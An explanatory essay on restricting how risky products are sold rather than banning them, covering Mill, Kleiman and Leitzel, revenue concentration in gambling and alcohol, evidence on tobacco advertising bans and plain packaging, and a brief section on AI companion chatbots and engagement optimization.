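# Allowing a product while restricting its commercial optimization, from gambling and tobacco to AI companions

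## What does it mean to allow a product but restrict how it is sold?

Adults in Australia may buy cigarettes, but the companies that make them may not advertise them, sponsor football clubs, or print their own logos and colours on the packet. The law lets people smoke but restricts what sellers may do to attract new smokers or get existing ones to smoke more. Governments have set similar rules for gambling, alcohol and cannabis, and legislators have recently begun to consider them for chatbots that people treat as friends or partners.

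Such laws restrict commercial optimization, which means adjusting a product, its price or its promotion to raise the seller's revenue, whether or not the user benefits. Every business does some of this, usually without hurting anyone. It becomes a concern when much of the revenue comes from buyers who are harmed by their use of the product.

A government can allow a product without letting companies sell it like any other consumer good. Kleiman and Ziskind (2019) pointed out in *Lawful access to cannabis* that "legalisation" does not name a specific policy. Legal cannabis could be cheap or expensive. It could be sold by ordinary companies, consumer co-operatives or the state, or by nobody if the law only let people grow their own. Prohibition can also be partial. American alcohol Prohibition (1920–1933) outlawed most supply but did not restrict purchase and possession in the same way, according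 to the Cato Institute's *Just Say Nudge*. Restrictions on sellers can therefore amount to a ban if they go far enough, because a right to drink is of little use to someone who can find no lawful seller and cannot brew.

### Three kinds of restriction

A promotion limit is a rule on advertising, sponsorship, packaging, bonuses or other ways of stimulating demand. The Australian cigarette rules are an example.

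A design limit is a rule on features of the product itself, such as speed, stake size, rewards or session length. Since 2019, the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting machines in British betting shops has been £2 a spin, down from £100. People can still play, but the machines take their money more slowly.

A supply limit is a rule on who may sell a product. In some American states, including Utah, Pennsylvania and Alabama, only outlets that the state runs or controls may sell hard liquor. The drug policy scholar Mark Kleiman cited these stores as a model for cannabis in *How Not to Make a Hash Out of Cannabis Legalization* (Washington Monthly, 2014). The hope is that a different kind of seller will have different goals and less reason to push the product.

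Taxes, age limits and warnings often accompany these rules, but they act on the buyer. A tax raises the price but leaves the seller as free as before to advertise and redesign the product. For flavoured cannabis, UNSW's *Cannabis regulation lessons from alcohol and tobacco* (2024) lists both a ban on flavours and an extra tax on them as options with support from tobacco research. The ban would force sellers to change the product, while the tax would let them keep making it for the customers who will pay. An age limit restricts who may buy but doesn't change the product adults get. A warning informs buyers and leaves them to act on the information. In *American Moneyline*, a policy brief on online gambling, Coyne (2026) argued that this is not enough when the seller is a gambling corporation, and that regulators should restrict the most addictive features for everyone.

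These kinds of restriction overlap somewhat. If a state caps cannabis production and auctions the quotas, it limits supply, but as Kleiman noted in Washington Monthly, the price also rises and the public collects the difference, much as with a tax. Plain cigarette packets usually carry large health warnings too, so it is hard to tell whether the plain design or the warning put a smoker off.

### Mill and the gambling house

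The idea that using a product and selling it might deserve different treatment goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, which is now called the harm principle. On this principle, the law should ordinarily leave drinkers and gamblers alone, because they mostly hurt themselves. But in the fifth chapter, Mill wrote that trade "is a social act" because selling to the public affects other people's interests, so the seller's conduct comes, in principle, under society's jurisdiction.

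But Mill also saw that banning the sale of a product can amount to banning its use. He objected to the Maine Law, an American prohibition on alcohol sales, because its purpose was to make alcohol hard to get. He thought it violated the buyer's liberty rather than the seller's.

Mill then asked whether, if a person is free to do something foolish, everyone else should be free to encourage him. He thought they generally should, because people who may decide for themselves must be able to exchange opinions and take advice. He hesitated only over advisers who make a living from their advice. He thought society must tolerate gambling, for example, but questioned whether a person should be free to keep a gambling-house.

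Mill argued both for and against letting people keep gambling-houses. He reasoned in favour that earning money from a lawful act cannot make it criminal, and that if society may only dissuade people from gambling, others should be just as free to persuade them. He also argued that the state need not be certain gambling is bad to try to exclude the influence of people who have a financial interest in promoting it. Nothing is lost, he thought, if people choose, well or badly, "on their own prompting". Friends could then gamble at home or in a club they paid for themselves, while public gambling-houses stayed illegal. Mill conceded that such a ban never fully works, but it would force the houses into enough secrecy that only people who went looking would find them, and he thought society should aim for no more than that. A modern advertising ban achieves much the same aim while letting the business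 stay open.

He would not say which side won. What bothered him was "the moral anomaly" of punishing the accessory while the principal goes free.

Mill was firmer about ordinary selling. He argued that almost anything on sale can be used to excess, and that sellers profit when it is. He didn't think this justified prohibiting alcohol, because moderate drinkers need someone to sell to them. But he called the dealers' interest in promoting intemperance "a real evil" that justified the state in imposing restrictions and demanding guarantees that would otherwise infringe liberty. He accepted limiting licences to sellers of good character and setting opening hours to help the police keep order. He rejected taxes meant only to make drink harder to obtain, which he considered a milder form of prohibition, but he approved of taxing drink for revenue, up to the rate that raised the most. He also rejected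 cutting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because he thought it treated working people as children.

Mill's arguments therefore give good support for stopping a distiller from advertising, but little for reducing the number of off-licences.

### Grudging toleration

In *Reductio ad Absurdum* (2008), part of an online debate at Cato Unbound, Kleiman cited Mill for the view that drinking can be a person's own business while commerce is "irreducibly social", so the law can reasonably ask sellers of dangerous goods to moderate the danger. He called the resulting policy, under which use is legal but discouraged, grudging toleration. He had set it out in *Neither Prohibition nor Legalization* (1992), an essay for the journal *Dædalus*, and in his book *Against Excess* (1992). The New York Times, in a passage reposted by NYU's Marron Institute, added that the policy also needs a shared sense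 that the behaviour is "permitted but just barely".

According to the abstract of the 1997 reprint of Kleiman's essay, grudging toleration would not solve the drug problem. Society would still bear some burdens from drug abuse and some from drug control, and he thought the policy would fail for cocaine.

His version also restricted buyers. In *Against Excess* he proposed that drinkers and marijuana users hold a licence and keep to a monthly quota. A libertarian reviewer, in Reason's *Bringing Up the Middle*, observed that readers would find the same system intrusive for alcohol and surprisingly loose for marijuana. This suggests that people's reactions to these policies depend heavily on what the law already is.

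Kleiman changed his mind about who should supply cannabis, but he consistently wanted to limit its marketing. In *Against the Ban on Cannabis Smoking; for the Ban on Cannabis Commerce* (2008), he proposed "non-commercial legalization", under which people could grow cannabis and give it away. He knew that some would sell it anyway and thought the police should mostly ignore them. "But there wouldn't be billboards," Mother Jones quoted him as saying in *Growing Your Own* (2009). By 2014, Colorado and Washington had licensed commercial growers and shops. In a Washington Monthly article that year, Kleiman argued instead for state-run stores, with private growers contractually barred from marketing to the public. He wanted health departments to run the stores because revenue departments had pushed sales when they ran state lotteries. He also suggested a milder measure, letting users set their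 own periodic purchase limits, which he and Ziskind took up again in 2019.

### Rules that work for rational and irrational buyers

In *From Harm to Robustness* (2005), Jim Leitzel of the University of Chicago looked for a principle that would allow the state some control of vice without allowing it to control everything. If the state may protect adults from heroin for their own good, the same reasoning might justify protecting them from opera. Leitzel noted that Turkmenistan had banned opera and Uzbekistan had banned billiards.

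Leitzel started from an exception that Mill himself had made, for people too excited or absorbed to think properly. Addictive products put a fair number of users in something like that state. Leitzel also relied on a finding from behavioural economics about how people treat the near future. Many people take $1,000 today over $1,075 in a week. If the choice is instead between $1,000 in 227 days and $1,075 in 234 days, many of the same people choose to wait, though when day 227 comes they will presumably want the $1,000 after all. They make sensible plans and then abandon them, and a seller who is present at that moment profits.

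Nobody can tell from outside which purchases are lapses and which are considered choices. Leitzel's robustness principle therefore holds that a policy on vice should work fairly well both if every adult is completely rational and if many of them sometimes are not. Prohibition fails the first condition because it takes a great deal from people who know what they are doing, and a free market fails the second. In his view, one rule that meets both is to make heroin buyers order three days ahead and let them cancel at any time. A determined user can still get heroin, while someone with a sudden craving has time to reconsider.

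The principle permits measures that Mill rejected. A government could limit the number of shops purely to make impulsive buying inconvenient, as long as this placed only a small burden on people who had thought about their purchase. It could also ban advertising and sell only through state stores. Leitzel developed the case for the principle in *Regulating Vice* (2007), which covers alcohol, tobacco, gambling and commercial sex. People who accept the principle can still disagree about a particular rule, because how much weight to give each half of the test is a matter of judgment. *Just Say Nudge*, which builds on Leitzel's proposals, doubts that limiting the number of sellers is worth the inconvenience to low-risk buyers.

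Kleiman thought Leitzel was asking the right questions but was less confident about the practicalities. The heaviest tenth of users consume at least half of any drug, so even a moderately tight licensing system could leave illegal dealers with a huge market.

Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute also rejects the middle ground, but in favor of prohibition. *The Case for Prohibiting Vice* (Lehman, 2026) argues that adding up harms never settles the question, because each side can always find more of them, and that addiction is bad in itself because it leaves people less able to govern themselves or take part in governing a republic. Lehman also objects to companies that profit from their customers' dependence. This last objection fits poorly with the prohibition in his title, because a government could restrict what companies do to dependent customers and leave the product legal,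 as Kleiman wanted.

### AI companions and who uses them

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. An AI companion is a chatbot that sustains a personal or emotional relationship with its user. On apps such as Replika and Character.AI, the user talks to a character with a name and a personality, often for weeks or months, about work, loneliness, sex or what to have for dinner. The replies come from a large language model, which is software that produces plausible text based on patterns in a very large amount of writing.

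Companion chatbots are hard to separate from general assistants. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) defined companion chatbots as those designed and marketed for emotional support or social interaction. But it concluded that the label is of little use for policy, because people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, where the same risks arise. Only some legal definitions cover general assistants.

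Engagement optimization is commercial optimization that aims to increase how long, how often or how intensely people use a product. Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion. When the user says goodnight, one version says goodnight back and the other asks a question about her day. If the company chooses whichever version people use for longer, it is optimizing for engagement. It can do this without finding out whether those people would rather have gone to sleep.

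In paid persuasion, a third party pays the chatbot's operator to influence a user's beliefs or purchases. The same user might mention that she sleeps badly, and the companion might recommend a mattress whose maker has paid for the mention. One sentence from a companion she trusts could persuade her without any long sessions, so a rule against engagement optimization would not necessarily prevent this.

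Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way depend heavily on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI* (2026). It found that 51% did not use chatbots at all and 24% used them daily. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to search for information. The 10% and the 4% may include many of the same people, so they should not be added together. Four percent of American adults is roughly ten million people. Pew also found that one in five adults under 30 got emotional support from chatbots. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) gives Pew's figures for teenagers as 12% for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

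Some estimates are higher than Pew's 4%. JCOTS cited a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which around a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year. Elon University put companion-style use at 27% of American adults, but as Shimabukuro (2026) pointed out, its question was much broader than Pew's and included people who use a chatbot for amusement. Pew's figure is the better guide to companionship in the ordinary sense, though some people may not want to tell a pollster that they have an AI companion.

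## Why restrict the seller rather than the user?

The main argument for restricting sellers of risky products is that they have an incentive to encourage harmful use. A small share of users does most of the drinking or betting, and these heavy users supply much of the revenue and suffer much of the harm. A company that tries to raise its revenue will therefore tend to encourage the most damaging use, whether or not anyone there intends it. Punishing or rationing users would leave this incentive in place, while a rule on sellers can limit how they act on it.

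Researchers have measured the concentration of spending fairly well. The link between heavy spending and harm is looser.

### Who brings in the money

Online gambling offers the best data because operators record every bet. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) analysed about 139,000 British accounts at seven large operators over the year to June 2019. The top 10% of accounts supplied 79% of revenue and the top 1% supplied 37%, while the bottom half supplied about 0.5%. Everyone in the top 1% staked at least £70,000 that year, but most of that money came back as winnings, and a typical loss was a few thousand pounds.

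Forrest and McHale ranked the accounts by the amount staked rather than the amount lost. Ranking by losses would have made the biggest losers appear to supply more than 100% of revenue, because about a tenth of customers finished the year ahead and other customers' losses paid for their winnings.

Surveys are a poorer guide to gambling losses. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 514 customers of an Australian betting site in which only 4% could report their net win or loss for the past month to within 10% of the true figure. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, which uses Norwegian account records, adds that surveys probably reach too few heavy gamblers, who also tend to underestimate their losses.

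For alcohol, most of the available evidence comes from surveys. In *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?*, Bhattacharya, Angus and colleagues (2018) combined a survey of drinking with a survey of spending, both from 2013 and 2014. The quarter of the population who drank more than the government's low-risk guideline of 14 units a week (about six pints of beer) accounted for 68% of sales revenue. The heaviest-drinking 4% drank 30% of the alcohol but accounted for only 23% of the revenue, because heavy drinkers tend to buy cheaper drinks.

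Cannabis researchers have mostly measured the quantity people consume. Callaghan, Sanches and colleagues, in *Who consumes most of the cannabis in Canada?* (2019), found that the top 10% of Canadian users consumed 66% of the cannabis in 2018. *Differentiating people who use cannabis heavily through latent class analysis* (2023) attributes almost 80% of consumption to daily and near-daily users. If these users pay less per gram, their share of revenue will be somewhat lower than their share of consumption, as it is with alcohol.

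Some concentration of spending is normal in any business and isn't a public problem by itself. Forrest and McHale cite research on 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers brought in 67% of turnover on average, compared with 89% of revenue in their own gambling data. Harm can also occur without concentration. Forrest and McHale point out that if 1,000 customers each spent £200 a week on the same betting product, spending would be perfectly equal, but a regulator would still have reason to worry.

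### What a seller loses when heavy users cut back

Suppose a company has 1,000 users and takes £100,000 a year. The top 100 users bring in £60,000, or £600 each, and the other 900 bring in £40,000, or about £44 each. American lotteries come close to this pattern. *Lottery Spending* (2015) found that the top 10% of players accounted for 58% of spending.

If the top 100 halve their use and prices stay the same, the company loses £30,000, which is 30% of its revenue, even though the other 90% of its users have changed nothing. To make up the loss, it would have to persuade the other 900 to spend 75% more, or find another 675 users like them. Profit could fall by a much larger percentage than revenue. If the company had £70,000 of fixed costs, its £30,000 profit would fall to zero.

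The company can end up favouring heavy users without deciding to. Suppose it tests a feature that makes heavy users play 10% more but annoys light users, who play 10% less. If revenue from heavy users rises by £6,000 and revenue from light users falls by £4,000, the company keeps the feature without having to look at who is playing more or why.

### Voluntary codes

Sellers that earn much of their revenue from heavy users will probably accept measures that barely affect heavy use and be reluctant to adopt ones that would reduce it. The British government's Public Health Responsibility Deal (2010–15) invited alcohol companies to make voluntary pledges, such as adding warning labels, funding awareness campaigns and acting on under-age sales. More than 100 producers and retailers endorsed a commitment to help people drink within the guidelines.

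Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated that if every heavy drinker in England cut down to the guideline of 14 units a week, alcohol sales revenue would fall by 38%, or £13 billion. The estimated fall was 24% if people gave up their cheapest drinks first and 51% if they gave up their most expensive first. During a parliamentary inquiry in 2009, MPs asked four times what would happen to businesses if people kept to the guidelines, and never got a direct answer. Pytell and Rastegar concluded in *Alcohol Consumption Within Guideline Levels Could Mean a 38% Drop in Revenue* that people should be wary when the industry endorses self-regulation.

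The alcohol industry responds that people can "drink less, but drink better", so a brewer who sells fewer pints can charge more for each. But Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that a pub pint would have to cost £2.64 more to make up the lost revenue, a far bigger rise than in the previous decade. Gambling companies have even less room to charge more, because a bet at given odds has no premium version.

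Some British gambling companies have turned away heavy spenders. According to the regulator's figures, which Forrest and McHale discuss, the largest online operators' revenue fell by about 16% as they withdrew from riskier customers, even though they had more active accounts. One operator reportedly cut the share of its income from "high spending customers" from 19% to 5% in three years, though nobody published a definition of high spending. Forrest and McHale suggest that the companies were responding to pressure. The regulator had imposed £188 million in penalties between 2017 and March 2023, and the government was reviewing the law. The example shows that companies can restrain themselves, but it is better evidence that the threat of regulation works than that voluntary codes do.

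### Rational addiction and its critics

None of this matters much if heavy users are getting what they want. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed how that could be true even of addicts in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, each drink gives pleasure now and adds to a stock of past drinking. A larger stock makes the drinker worse off overall but makes the next drink more valuable to him, which is how the model represents craving. He foresees this and chooses the lifetime pattern of drinking he likes best. He may still be unhappy, but he would be unhappier if someone made him stop.

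On this view, the state has reason to step in when drinkers harm other people or don't know the risks, but not when informed drinkers harm only themselves. Lehman notes that libertarians use the theory to argue that the market should satisfy a heroin user's wants just as it does anyone else's.

Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi kept much of this model in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) but changed its assumption about how people weigh the future. They found that smokers look ahead, since they cut down after a state passed a tax increase but before it took effect. But people can look ahead and still abandon their plans, as in Leitzel's example of choosing between $1,000 now and $1,075 a week later.

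The difference comes down to one extra term. Let *u*₀ be a person's wellbeing today, *u*₁ tomorrow's and so on. Becker and Murphy's drinker maximizes

*u*₀ + δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …

where δ is a number slightly below 1, so each further day counts a little less. Gruber and Köszegi's smoker maximizes

*u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …)

where β is also below 1 and marks down everything that isn't happening now.

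Suppose β is one half and, for simplicity, δ is 1. An evening at the casino gives a gambler pleasure worth 10 that night and does him harm worth 15 the next day. A week beforehand, both are in the future, so he halves them, compares 5 with 7.5 and decides to stay at home. On the evening itself, the pleasure counts in full but the harm still counts for half, so he compares 10 with 7.5 and goes. If β were 1, he would decide to stay at home both times.

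Economists call the harm a gambler does to his later self an internality, by analogy with externalities, the harms people do to others. If a casino texts him a free bet, he has simply received a discount under Becker and Murphy's theory, but under Gruber and Köszegi's the offer may break his resolution not to gamble. He might pay for help in keeping that resolution, but the casino has little reason to provide it because it earns less when customers stay at home.

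Gruber and Köszegi concluded that cigarette taxes should be higher, a measure aimed at the buyer. Their theory therefore supports addressing self-control problems, but it doesn't show that the seller is the right target. Showing that requires further evidence that sellers' promotions and designs cause lapses that wouldn't otherwise happen.

### Most users come to no harm

Most people who gamble heavily seem to avoid harm. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7–12% of gamblers who exceeded proposed safe limits experienced harm. Some big spenders are rich, and some just enjoy gambling a lot.

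*Gambling consumption and harm* reviews a Finnish survey in which 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending. Of these heavy spenders, 29% had a gambling problem, about ten times the 2.8% rate among gamblers as a whole. Heavy spending is a good warning sign of a gambling problem, but most heavy spenders do not have one.

Some gamblers lose far more than they can afford. *Gambling among indebted individuals* used bank records to study gamblers already in debt. The top 5%, about 650 people, had lost an average of €77,000 in a year. These records can't show how common such losses are among gamblers in general, but someone in debt who loses that much is unlikely to be happy with how much they gamble.

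The argument from concentrated revenue is more convincing for gambling than for alcohol. Russell Callaghan, who led the Canadian cannabis study, told The Varsity (*Who consumes the most cannabis in Canada*, 2019) that most of the common harms of alcohol come from light and moderate drinking, because so many more people drink that way. Halving heavy drinking would leave much of this harm in place, so a government that wanted to prevent it would have to get moderate drinkers to drink less too.

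### Advertising that informs

Advertising can also help buyers learn about prices and new products, including safer ones. A small brewer with a good alcohol-free beer will struggle against famous brands if it can't advertise it, so an advertising ban may protect the companies that already dominate the market.

This is a good objection to banning all advertising for products that differ in ways buyers care about, but a weaker one to banning other kinds of promotion. A bookmaker that advertises better odds gives gamblers useful information, which it doesn't do by offering its heaviest losers VIP status and free bets. A law could allow plain statements of price, strength and ingredients and ban other promotion, though an unknown brewer might struggle to get noticed with those statements alone.

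### Paternalism under another name

Critics say that rules on sellers are paternalistic because they indirectly restrict people's choices for their own good. Mill said much the same of bans on selling alcohol. Whether the critics are right depends on the rule.

If a government bans VIP schemes, the company can no longer use them to encourage a gambler, but he can still stake whatever he likes. A compulsory loss cap also limits the gambler himself. In 2022, Finland's state-approved gambling monopoly stopped customers losing more than €2,000 a month on online slots. The operator enforces the cap, but it stops an adult spending his own money as effectively as a law addressed to him would. A rule that slows down slot machines falls somewhere in between, because people who liked the faster game can no longer play it, including those who played for ten minutes a month.

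So a rule leaves the 90% of users in the example above unaffected only if it restricts heavy use alone, and the rules that target heavy use most precisely, such as loss caps, are also the most paternalistic. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody goes to jail for gambling too much under a loss cap, and that gamblers' choices were already being influenced before it. But they would do better to admit that a cap is paternalistic and argue that its benefits justify the paternalism.

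### The case for prohibition

If sellers profit from dependence, one can reasonably ask why the law should let them operate at all. A legal industry can spend its profits on lobbying, and regulators have to keep up with every new bonus and feature. A ban is simpler and probably reduces use. Lehman reports that half of American men now have a sports-betting account, up from almost none seven years earlier. Lehman also reports that research on states that legalized sports betting found more problem gambling and a 25% to 30% increase in bankruptcy.

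Cannabis shows a similar pattern. Jonathan Caulkins found in *Changes in self-reported cannabis use in the United States* (2024) that between 1979 and 2022, use fell when policy was stricter and rose when it was more liberal. Changing public attitudes may explain part of both trends. By 2022, 42% of past-month cannabis users were using it daily or nearly every day, compared with 11% of drinkers. The case for a ban grows stronger as casual users, whom it would inconvenience, become a smaller share of all users.

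But these comparisons are mostly between prohibition and commercial sale, so they don't show that a ban works better than legal sale with strict limits on the seller, which few American states have tried for either product. Illegal dealers also earn most from their heaviest customers, and Lehman himself says these dealers exploit dependence. Dealers will ignore any limit on promotion, and a ban gives them some of the customers legal sellers would have served.

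Leitzel's *Draft 3.5(a) of Regulating Vice* (2014) quotes Spinoza's advice that "It is best to grant what cannot be abolished". Leitzel thought the internet had made abolition even harder, because people can now gamble at home where nobody sees them. He also thought this privacy had led many people into addictive gambling who would have been at little risk in a casino. Governments therefore have more reason to want a ban that is now harder to enforce.

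## Do bans on tobacco advertising reduce smoking?

Britain took cigarette advertisements off television in 1965, and other governments have since banned almost every way of promoting tobacco. Broad bans probably reduce smoking modestly, mainly by discouraging people from starting. Researchers still disagree about the size of the effect, because governments often raised tobacco taxes and restricted smoking in public in the same years.

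### What a comprehensive ban covers

Article 13 of the World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires member countries to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years of joining the treaty (WHO, 2025). A country whose constitution rules out a full ban, perhaps because it protects advertising as free speech, must go as far as its constitution allows.

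WHO's tobacco control treaty covers anything with the "aim, effect or likely effect" of promoting tobacco, so something can count as promotion even if the company didn't intend to attract smokers. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation article 13* (2024) apply this definition broadly. They recommend that shops keep cigarettes out of sight and offer only a plain list of products and prices. They also recommend banning vending machines, because the machines themselves advertise tobacco. Free samples, discounts and loyalty schemes all count as promotion. Sponsorship includes any contribution to an event, activity or person, even if nobody publicises it, so a tobacco company may not pay for a concert, a tree-planting charity or a campaign against teenage smoking.

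The guidelines also cover brands used on both tobacco and other products. In brand stretching, a company puts a cigarette brand on another product, such as Camel boots. In brand sharing, it sells cigarettes under a brand known from another product. Journalists, artists and academics may still show and discuss smoking if no tobacco company pays them to.

Few countries go this far. The publisher BMJ Group reports that only 17 of the treaty's 182 parties ban every type of promotion on the list, while 37 ban none. Advertising also crosses borders. According to Génération Sans Tabac's *Tobacco and vaping advertising in Europe*, 13 of 26 European countries that claim to have comprehensive bans admit they don't cooperate enough with other states to keep out foreign promotion.

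### Where the money went after 1971

In 1971, the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio but not in other media. *The Effect of the 1971 Advertising Ban on Behavior* (Gallet, 1999) found that cigarette companies moved their spending to print. One study reported that their advertising spending grew 200% between 1970 and 1980, though inflation may account for much of that increase.

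Tobacco companies later moved most of their marketing spending from advertisements to promotions. Advertisements made up 82% of the industry's marketing spending in 1970, 67% in 1980 and 21% in 1990. Most of this shift came more than a decade after the broadcast ban, so the ban can't be the only cause. In 2022, the largest American companies spent $8.01 billion on cigarette marketing, 85.9% of it on price discounts to retailers and wholesalers, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They sold 173.5 billion cigarettes that year, so the discounts came to about 79 cents per packet of 20.

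The 1971 ban also removed some anti-smoking publicity, as a side effect. Before it, broadcasters had to carry one anti-smoking message for roughly every five cigarette advertisements, and this obligation ended when the advertisements did.

*Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 15 studies of American smoking after the advertising ban. Five found a statistically significant fall in consumption, and seven found a fall that was not significant. Two found a rise that was not significant, and one didn't give a direction. Estimates of the change ranged from a 3–4% fall to a 4.9% rise, which the researchers who found the rise attributed to the loss of anti-smoking messages.

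The economist Henry Saffer offers an explanation for these weak results in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (2003). Each extra advertisement increases smoking less than the one before, and cigarette companies advertise so much that the last ones have almost no effect. If a teenager sees 100 cigarette advertisements a month, a law that removes 30 of them will change little, even if the companies don't replace them. Removing the last 30, once the other 70 are gone, could have a large effect.

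If Saffer is right, this also weakens one of the tobacco industry's main long-standing arguments, that advertising only moves smokers from one brand to another. Many studies of national advertising budgets do find that spending more has no effect on total smoking, but they mostly compare very heavy advertising with slightly heavier advertising, so they don't show what would happen if advertising stopped.

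### Comparing countries

In *Tobacco Advertising*, Saffer and Chaloupka (1999) tested whether broad bans reduce smoking more than narrow ones. They used data from 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and classified each country in each year by how many of seven kinds of promotion it had banned. They called three or four bans limited and five or more comprehensive. They looked at how consumption changed, allowing for prices, incomes, unemployment, the share of cigarettes with filters, lasting differences between countries and trends common to all of them.

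A working paper estimated that comprehensive advertising bans reduce tobacco consumption by 6.3%. The version published in 2000 estimated that consumption would fall by 5.4% for tobacco and 7.4% for cigarettes if every OECD country adopted a comprehensive ban. Limited bans had no statistically significant effect.

Saffer and Chaloupka's finding that comprehensive bans reduce smoking depends heavily on the choice of years. Blecher (2008), in *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries*, recounts that they first analysed the whole period from 1970 to 1992, using four different sets of consumption figures. Comprehensive bans were associated with higher consumption in all four, though the difference was generally not significant. All four showed a significant fall only when they dropped the years before 1984. They explained that few countries had comprehensive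 bans in the early years, which left little to compare. This is a sensible reason, but the result is less convincing than if it had held for the whole period.

In *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans*, Nelson analyzed similar data for 20 countries and found no effect from bans. He found that demand for cigarettes changed around 1985, so in a study that starts in 1984, a decline with other causes may look like an effect of bans. He also pointed out that smoking trends may influence whether a government adopts a ban. Blecher replied that Nelson had reported his models selectively and relied partly on data that others could not check.

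Blecher's study covered 51 countries, 30 of them developing. In the developing countries, comprehensive bans reduced consumption, and limited bans also reduced it, but by far less. Limited bans may have had some effect because companies there did not yet advertise heavily enough to make a partial ban ineffective.

### Starting and quitting

The newest review, *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), gives larger figures. It includes 16 studies, which covered about half a million people, and pools those that were similar enough.

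| Outcome | Estimated change with a ban | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being a current smoker | 20% lower | 5% to 32% lower |
| Risk of starting to smoke | 37% lower | 18% to 52% lower |
| Odds of quitting | 10% higher | 14% lower to 40% higher |

A 20% fall in the odds of smoking means a slightly smaller percentage fall in the number of smokers. If 20 people in 100 smoke, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Reducing the odds by 20%, to 0.20, leaves about 17 smokers in 100.

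That would still be a very large effect for an advertising ban, and there are good reasons to doubt it. BMJ Group notes that most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group. Most also covered partial bans, which should have done very little if Saffer and Chaloupka were right. Either partial bans work better than they thought, or the pooled figures include the effects of other changes at the time. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so the 20% is an average over bans that may have had very different effects.

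Earlier reviews were less favourable to advertising bans. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* covered four of them, none of which showed clear reductions in smoking. Akter et al. (2023), in *A systematic review and network meta analysis of population level interventions*, mention another review that found limited evidence on bans but a substantial effect from tobacco prices.

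It is plausible that advertising bans affect starting more than quitting. A teenager who has never smoked may need some encouragement to try it, while someone who has smoked a packet a day for 20 years doesn't need advertising to keep smoking. But only three of the studies measured quitting, and their combined result is compatible with anything from slight harm to a substantial benefit.

If bans mainly reduce the number of new smokers, total smoking will fall slowly, as older smokers quit or die. Studies that look for a sudden drop could easily miss this. Saad and colleagues found a larger effect on the number of smokers in studies that ran for five to ten years than in shorter ones. An advertising ban may therefore deprive a tobacco company of many future customers while having little effect on the heavy smokers who supply much of its present revenue.

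Rules on shop displays might do more for existing smokers, because people who are trying to quit still see the displays when they buy groceries. Displays appear to prompt impulse purchases, and *Global Evidence on the Association between POS Advertising Bans and Youth Smoking* found that current smoking among young people was 27% lower in countries that banned point-of-sale advertising. But those countries differ in other ways too. *Impact of Point-of-Sale Tobacco Display Bans in Thailand* acknowledges that governments tend to introduce display bans together with other measures, which makes the separate effect of the bans hard to identify.

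### Plain packaging in Australia

By 2012, Australia had banned tobacco advertising almost everywhere except on the packet. In December of that year it became the first country to require plain packaging. Every packet had to be the same drab brown, with the brand name in small standard type. At the same time, the government enlarged the health warning from 30% of the front of the packet to 75%.

The Australian health department's *Post-Implementation Review* (2016) gives the official estimate of how much the new packets and larger warnings reduced smoking. The economist Tasneem Chipty used a large national survey by the polling company Roy Morgan to compare the 34 months before the change with the 34 months after it. The average smoking rate fell from 19.4% to 17.2%. After allowing for tax rises and the existing downward trend, Chipty attributed 0.55 percentage points of this fall, or about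 a quarter, to the packets and warnings together, which is equivalent to roughly 100,000 fewer smokers.

Philip Morris International had already paid for an analysis of the same survey by the economists Ashok Kaul and Michael Wolf (2014). They fitted a trend to smoking among 14- to 17-year-olds from 2001 to 2013 and found no sign that smoking fell faster after the packets changed. A second paper found no effect on smoking in the wider population either.

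Anthony Laverty and colleagues replied in the journal *Tobacco Control* (2015) that the method had too little statistical power to detect a realistic effect. If a survey reaches 250 teenagers a month and 6% of them smoke, 13 months of data give a margin of error of roughly 0.8 percentage points either way. Such a survey could miss an effect as large as the one Chipty later estimated for the whole population. The study of teenagers is therefore weak evidence that plain packaging failed, regardless of who funded it.

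Several tobacco-producing countries challenged Australia's packaging law at the World Trade Organization. Their experts reanalyzed the Australian data and again found no effect on smoking. The panel disagreed, concluding in 2018 that the packaging rules, combined with Australia's other measures, help reduce tobacco use.

The official estimate also has weaknesses, because it comes from one country and relies on a statistical model to separate the effect of the packets from everything else. A 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, concluded with limited confidence that plain packaging may reduce smoking.

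Even if the estimate is right, the number of smokers was only about 3% lower than it would otherwise have been. Saffer's theory might suggest a larger drop from removing the last place to advertise, but the people who see a packet are mostly smokers and those around them, and a fall in the number of new smokers would take years to show up in the total.

### Taxes, attitudes and prices

Most studies represent an advertising ban with a variable that is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. The effects of any unmeasured change at about the same time are therefore attributed to the ban. Finland banned all tobacco advertising in 1977, and one study found consumption 7% lower as a result. But Finland introduced other tobacco controls around the same time, and their effects couldn't be separated from the ban's.

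Taxes cause the same difficulty in Australia. The government raised tobacco duty by 25% in 2010 and began a series of 12.5% rises in December 2013, a year after the packets changed. Chipty's model adjusted for these rises, but the estimated effect is only half a percentage point, so a small error in the adjustment could change it substantially.

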